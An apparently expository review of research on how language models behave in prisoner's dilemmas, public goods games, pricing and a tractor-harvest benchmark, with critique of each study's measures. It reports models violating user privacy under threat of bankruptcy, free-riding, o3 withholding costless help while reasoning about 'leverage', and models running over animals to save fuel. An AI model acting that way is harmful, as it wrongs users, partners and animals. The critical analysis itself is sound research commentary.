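The self-interested version was less faithful. In the same game, its stated estimates were that about half of its opponents would repay cooperation and that 47% would cooperate even after it had defected. By those estimates, cooperating first is worth 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 10 = 27.5 and defecting is worth 0.47 × 90 + 0.53 × 15, or about 50, yet it cooperated in every run. Lu and colleagues suspect that too many of the training examples had payoffs that made cooperating first the best choice.

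It also did badly in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. When the offer was 15 out of 100 and refusing left it with 10, the self-interested version refused every time, although an agent that cared only about its own payoff would have taken the 15.

Lu and colleagues also estimated the utility-function weights that best explain each version's choices. The weight on what would happen if everyone did the same should have been 0.5 for *homo moralis* and 0 for the self-interested version. The estimates were 0.41 and 0.17, compared with 0.05 for GPT-4o before training. Training meant to make the model purely selfish apparently raised this weight instead of lowering it to 0, although Lu and colleagues warn that their data may not let them estimate it reliably.

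### Self-driving cars and prices

This training used only prisoner's dilemmas for both versions. Lu and colleagues then gave each version a scenario in which a self-driving car must either kill its passengers or hit 20 pedestrians. They asked it to imagine being in the car with a co-worker or a family member, and to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it would be to buy a car that makes each choice.

| | Car that saves the most lives: co-worker | Car that saves the most lives: family | Car that protects passengers: co-worker | Car that protects passengers: family |
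|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36.5 | 27 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o before training | 71 | 66 | 21 | 14 |
| Self-interested version | 87.5 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| *Homo moralis* version | 67 | 66 | 2 | 7 |

The self-interested version's interest in the life-saving car fell sharply when a relative was on board, while the *homo moralis* version's hardly changed. Lu and colleagues see this as self-interest responding to higher personal stakes, in contrast to a rule that treats everyone alike. That reading is doubtful because the model was supposed to be in the car both times, so a purely self-interested agent would have favored the car that protects passengers in both cases. The self-interested version almost never favored that car, even with a relative on board, and its formula doesn't include relatives. The *homo moralis* version's steadiness is not very striking either, because GPT-4o was nearly as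 steady before the training.

In the last experiment, two copies of a model set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. If each seller looked only to its own profit in a single round, both would charge 1.47. A monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.93. One prompt told the models to protect long-run profit, and the other encouraged them to explore and mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales. These are the average prices in the last 20 rounds:

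| | Prompt about long-run profit | Prompt about undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested version | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| *Homo moralis* version | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Customers did best with the *homo moralis* version. With only three runs for each prompt, the exact figures are uncertain, but the order was the same under both prompts. When a *homo moralis* seller faced a self-interested one under the prompt about long-run profit, the *homo moralis* seller charged 1.68 and the self-interested one charged 1.66, which was less than it charged against its own copy.

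The formula implies higher prices than the ones Lu and colleagues call consistent with Kantian preferences. A *homo moralis* seller considers what its profit would be if both sellers charged the same price, and that profit rises with the shared price up to 1.93. If two such sellers gave equal weight to the two parts of the formula, they would settle at about 1.71 in a single round. Under the prompt about undercutting, the trained model charged 1.44, which is less than even a selfish seller would charge.

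The formula leaves out customers, but this did no harm here because the model didn't follow it. This is not reassuring, since nobody designed the model to depart from the formula, and a model that had learned it better would have charged more. Perhaps the training examples led GPT-4o to act on a general idea of a decent person, which it already had from human writing, rather than on the formula, but the experiment can't settle this.

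It also leaves the model's reasons uncertain. In the training examples, the calculation that leads to the answer includes imagining that everyone acts the same way. In the games, however, Lu and colleagues limited answers to 20 characters, so the model had no room to write the calculation out. The model changed its behaviour when mutual cooperation stopped being best, which suggests that it had learned to respond to the fact that matters under the formula. But that fact is only what the model's own payoff would be if everyone acted the same way, and a moral reason would not usually lead a player to exploit someone who has just cooperated.

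## What do language-model agents do when the moral choice costs them?

Researchers can put a language-model agent in a game where the profitable move is morally wrong and count how often the agent makes it. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) did this with nine models in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, using a set of games called MoralSim. They used the models as released, without the extra training in self-interest or morality that Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o.

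### The MoralSim games

In each game the model plays John, who deals with Kate month after month in one of three moral settings:

- Contractual Reporting: John and Kate are business partners who have signed a contract to report their monthly earnings truthfully and pool them.
- Privacy Protection: they run rival AI companies, and either can improve its product by training on private data such as scraped emails and chats.
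- Green Production: they sell rival household cleaners marketed as environmentally safe, and either can save money at the environment's expense.

Each setting comes in two versions. The first is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose 88 customers are looking for an AI service this month. If both companies respect privacy, each gets 44. If only one violates it, that company gets 66 and the other gets 22. If both violate it, journalists find out, the number of customers falls to 60, and each company gets 30.

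The second version is a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pool that the players then divide equally. A model's morality score is the share of rounds in which it cooperated. For the public goods game, the score is instead the share of the amount due that the model contributed, on average.

Backmann and colleagues also wrote a version of each game with no moral setting. Kate was a fixed program that either always cooperated or always defected. In half the games, John would go bankrupt if he earned less than 20 in a month. There were 32 combinations in all, and each model played each one five times. The prompts described the situation but did not tell the model what to aim for.

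| Model | Morality score, neutral (%) | Morality score, moral settings (%) | Relative payoff, moral settings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8 | 76.3 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 | 32.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 48.7 | 49.3 |
| o3-mini | 20.1 | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8 | 30.1 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6 | 22.7 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 15.3 | 83.5 |
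| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 7.9 | 91.5 |

Every model cooperated more in the moral settings than in the neutral one, so the moral descriptions affected their behavior. But no model behaved morally throughout. All nine models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

The models' behavior also varied widely between games, which the averages don't show. More than half of Qwen's total came from one combination, the public goods version of the contract setting with an honest partner and no threat of bankruptcy, where it always reported its earnings truthfully. DeepSeek-R1 was always truthful there too, but it almost never cooperated in any prisoner's dilemma. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the prisoner's dilemma prompts may make cheating seem legitimate by listing it as one of two options.

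The threat of bankruptcy lowered every model's score. In the prisoner's dilemma about privacy, against a rival that always respected privacy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the same in every round without the threat but in only 1.7% of rounds with it. With 88 customers, respecting privacy would have earned it 44, more than twice what it needed to survive. It could not be sure that the rival would keep respecting privacy, but it had no evidence otherwise when it began violating privacy itself.

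### What the payoff score measures

The relative payoff compares what the model earned in a round with the most and the least it could have earned, given what Kate did:

Relative payoff = (income − lowest possible income) / (highest possible income − lowest possible income)

Backmann and colleagues report that payoffs fell as cooperation rose, but this follows from how they defined the morality score and the relative payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model has only two moves and defecting always earns more, so cooperating gives a relative payoff of 0% and defecting gives 100%. In the public goods game, John gets back half of every unit he contributes, so contributing nothing gives a relative payoff of 100%, contributing everything gives 0%, and contributing 70% gives 30%. In both games, the relative payoff is 100% minus the morality score, and the last two columns of the table add up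 to between 98 and 101 for every model.

The relative payoff also doesn't show how much an agent gives up by making the moral choice. With 88 customers, respecting privacy leaves John with 22 fewer customers if Kate respects it too, but only 8 fewer if she doesn't. The relative payoff counts both losses as a full drop from 100% to 0%.

Because Kate's behaviour is fixed, John can never gain anything by being honest. Suppose instead that she played Tit for Tat for twelve months. If John always respected privacy, he would get 12 × 44 = 528 customers. If he always violated it, he would get 66 in the first month and 30 in each of the other eleven, for a total of 396. Yet the relative payoff would be 0% for always respecting privacy and 100% for always violating it.

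MoralSim therefore shows how often models accept a loss, but not how large a loss morality brings.

The experiment doesn't cleanly separate morality from self-interest either. The models were not told that Kate was a fixed program, so a selfish model might cooperate early to encourage her to cooperate later. Giving up profit isn't necessarily irrational, since the payoffs measure only customers or money, and a rational agent can also care about users' privacy.

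The public goods game in MoralSim's moral settings is also unusual because the pool does not grow before the players divide it. Normally it does, so everyone is better off if everyone pays. Here, if John reports earnings of 93 and Kate reports nothing, he hands her 46.5. Backmann and colleagues call this the "degenerate case", in which neither the individual nor the group has a financial reason to pay. This makes the game a poor test of whether models see the benefits of cooperation, but it may be a better test of morality, because the contract, the users and the environment are the only reasons left for paying.

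### Does morality require cooperating with a cheat?

In half of the games, Kate always defects. If she reports no earnings month after month and takes half of John's, most people would think it acceptable for him to stop paying her. In the privacy setting, a violation wrongs the users, so Kate's misconduct does not excuse John for wronging them too. MoralSim scores both cases the same way.

A partner who played Tit for Tat for twelve months would score 100% with an honest Kate and 8.3% with a dishonest one, because he would cooperate with the dishonest Kate only in the first month. He would average 54%, well below GPT-4o-mini's score, although many people would consider his behaviour fair in a business partnership.

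The next table shows how often two of the models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when there was no threat of bankruptcy.

| Setting | GPT-4o, Kate cooperates | GPT-4o, Kate defects | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kate cooperates | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kate defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 100% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 10.0% |
| Privacy | 40.0% | 75.0% | 100% | 25.0% |
| Green production | 61.7% | 80.0% | 95.0% | 36.7% |

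Claude retaliated in all three settings, including the two where retaliating would harm other people or the environment. GPT-4o retaliated only against the business partner who broke her contract, which seems to be the right distinction.

GPT-4o violated privacy more often when its rival respected it, which is stranger. An agent gains more by cheating in that case, so one that valued privacy as much as 15 customers would behave this way. But the evidence that GPT-4o weighs privacy like this is weak, because the 40% figure comes from two games in which it always respected privacy and three in which it never did.

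Even in MoralSim's contract setting, a model can stop paying a cheat only by lying about its earnings. John could reasonably tell Kate the truth and withhold her share until she paid his, but the game doesn't allow that.

### Do models that reason more cooperate less?

The two lowest scorers in MoralSim, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, scored higher than two models that were not reasoning at length. Other researchers have tested more directly whether reasoning at length is linked to less moral choices.

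Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, first gave GPT-4o a four-player public goods game in which the pool doubles before the players divide it. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it worked through 15 steps of reasoning. In one trial, though, the last step was to "ensure self-interest". GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, but following an instruction like that changes the question it is answering as well as the amount of reasoning it does.

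Li and Shirado then compared models from four companies, with and without explicit reasoning, in single-round games. Each figure is the number of times out of 100 that the model cooperated.

| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
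| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

Cooperation fell in every row, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o and o1 are separate models that may differ in many ways besides reasoning. The Claude comparison is cleaner because extended thinking is a feature of the same model, and the small drop there shows that reasoning at length doesn't have to make a model selfish.

Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points over ten rounds, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions. The calculating model, o1, thus did better than its companions while reducing the group's earnings, as one would expect from the prisoner's dilemma.

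Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, added rewards and punishments. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds, each of which went as follows:

1. Each agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group whose members could not.
2. It received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its group's pool.
3. The pool grew by 60%, and the group divided it equally.
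4. Members of the first group received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend. One token spent on a reward gave its target 1 token, and one spent on a punishment cost its target 3.

If all seven joined the first group and contributed everything, each would end a round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributed. But in a group of seven, a contributor gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it puts in.

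The four models without explicit reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. Llama 3.3 70B contributed the most, slightly more than the average of 18.3 tokens that people contributed in an earlier experiment.

Results from OpenAI's o3-mini complicate the conclusion that reasoning makes agents behave worse. The model has three settings for how much it reasons, and its average contribution rose with them, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. But the 12.6 figure comes from a single run, in which the agents punished one another so much that they earned an average of only 37 tokens a round, less than if nobody had contributed or punished.

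Llama explained that it contributed everything because this would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". That is a mistake, since it got back only 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed, although Llama also hoped to attract rewards, which is a better reason. o1-mini correctly worked out that it would gain by contributing nothing. If a model cooperates only because it has miscalculated, its cooperation is hardly moral, and better reasoning will naturally reduce it.

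Some cooperation may not involve any judgement about the other player. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), three models with explicit reasoning switched off cooperated in at least 99.9% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, whether they were shown no previous rounds or the last 80. But in another game, the behaviour of one of them, Llama 4 Scout, varied in a way that no plausible view about fairness would produce. It cooperated every time when it was shown no previous rounds, 0.2% of the time when it was shown one, 99.3% when it was shown three and never when it was shown five.

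### What newer models do

The models in the two 2025 studies of reasoning are now old. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, several of them released in 2026, on 38 games. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma whose length the players knew, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48.4%. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, generation or ability to reason. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without its thinking mode and 26.5% with it, a much smaller difference than Li and Shirado found for the previous version.

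Some of these models differed in the last round, when the other player could no longer punish defection. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, as Gauthier's straightforward maximiser would if it cooperated only for the sake of later rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth round, and it mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in its recorded reasoning. Affonso takes this as a sign that it values cooperation for its own sake, but admits that it may not have applied the argument for defecting in the last round.

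*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested three newer reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. The other player's strategy had by far the largest effect on whether they cooperated. Its reputation also mattered, with cooperation averaging 61.9 towards players with a good reputation and 41.5 towards those with a bad one. The emotions it displayed made no clear difference. These models seem closer to conditional cooperators than to the free riders of 2025.

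A model can also reason its way into withholding help when it gains nothing by doing so. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help one another without giving anything up. OpenAI's o3 still treated the task as a negotiation and withheld help, which sound calculation would not have led it to do. Its private reasoning contained 373 uses of terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position".

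### How much will a model pay?

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models will use extra fuel to avoid running over an animal. A model drives two tractors harvesting corn. When an animal blocks a tractor's way, the tractor stops, and the model can either drive over the animal using no extra fuel or go around it, usually using 2 extra units. In the paper's example, a tractor starts with 208 units. Hitting a rock uses up 10 units, and all nine models avoided at least 99% of the rocks, so they understood the controls and how much fuel their choices would use.

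One briefing told the models that their team would receive a score for its harvest, teamwork and morality, but didn't define morality. Under this briefing, GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4% of the animals and GPT-4o mini drove over 98.8%. Five of the six reasoning models in the comparison stayed below 6%. Under a neutral briefing that didn't mention morality, all six drove over more than 84%.

The sacrifice a detour required seems too small to explain this. No tractor ran out of fuel, and GPT-5.6 Terra brought in the best harvest while killing three animals. About one in five detours required no sacrifice, so the models almost certainly killed some animals under the neutral briefing without gaining anything.

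The moral briefing made morality part of the goal, so it doesn't show that a model will give up its goal for the sake of an animal. An agent that cared only about the team's score would also have gone around the animals if it expected them to count towards the score. The neutral briefing comes closer to testing whether a model will make that sacrifice, and the models did badly under it.

The concern that the moral briefing produced was also easy to weaken. When Brazilek and colleagues added four bullet points about how the tractor works, Claude Sonnet 5 went from killing 3% of the animals to 18%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 4% to 39%. Irrelevant text of the same length had no such effect. Every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, which suggests that they were partly protecting the farmer's property.

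Four of six models changed their choices when the amount of fuel required to spare an animal changed, as one would expect from an agent that weighs the animal's life against fuel. These four were therefore not following an absolute rule against killing animals. The result doesn't establish that the same model would give a life the same weight in another situation.

### Are the models' choices consistent?

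Consistency matters for both rationality and moral responsibility. An agent whose preferences change with irrelevant details doesn't meet decision theory's standard of rationality, and an agent whose principles change that way can hardly be acting on them.

The most favourable evidence comes from asking models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between many pairs of outcomes. They found that the choices were fairly coherent, and that a single utility function fitted them better in larger models. But a model might rank outcomes consistently when asked and still not act on that ranking in a game.

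GPT-4o's behaviour in MoralSim is hard to fit to any one utility function. In the contract version of the prisoner's dilemma, being honest with a partner who always reports nothing earns GPT-4o 22 instead of 30 in a typical month, and it was honest in 6.7% of rounds. In the public goods version, with earnings of 93, honesty towards the same kind of partner costs it 46.5, and it was honest every time. GPT-4o therefore usually chose not to give up 8 to be honest, but always gave up almost six times as much in the other game. The main difference in wording is that the first prompt lists reporting zero as an option. A rational agent can treat two situations differently if it cares about what distinguishes them, but it is hard to see why any agent would care whether the prompt lists that option.

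Results for a single model can also differ widely between studies. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas in Li and Shirado's study, but 8.3% of the time in Affonso's, which repeated the game and labelled the moves with arbitrary letters. Neither figure alone can be taken as the model's general level of cooperation.

Backmann and colleagues checked whether rewording the prompts mattered. They asked GPT-4o to write three paraphrases of each of two prompts, and tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on them. Morality scores changed by an average of 1.8 percentage points, which they regard as highly consistent. But only a model with an intermediate score could have shown much change, and in three of the four cases the original score was 100% or close to zero. The only real test was therefore GPT-4o in the privacy setting, where it originally scored 75%.

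Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions in models' answers to moral problems. They told each model to reason as a deontologist, a utilitarian or a virtue ethicist, and gave it three versions of each problem. The problems involved conflicts such as truth against consequences and fairness against efficiency. AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into formal logic, with symbols for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. Nokhiz and colleagues then compared the answers in pairs. The share of pairs containing a contradiction ranged from almost zero to 78%.

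The three models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, were all small, and none was from 2026. The method may also exaggerate their inconsistency. The versions of each problem emphasised slightly different moral tensions, so some changes in a model's answers could be reasonable. Translating a rule such as "never lie" may also introduce a contradiction if the model left an obvious exception unstated. Each problem has only three pairs to compare, so one doubtful translation makes a large difference.

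Newer and larger models can also have this difficulty. In HarvestBench, GPT-5.6 Terra avoided some hay bales to prevent damage and crushed others as "safe to flatten". A fresh copy of the model made each decision without access to the earlier ones, so no copy could detect that it was contradicting another. Giving the copies a shared record of their choices might make Terra more consistent, but the result could just as easily be that it crushes everything.
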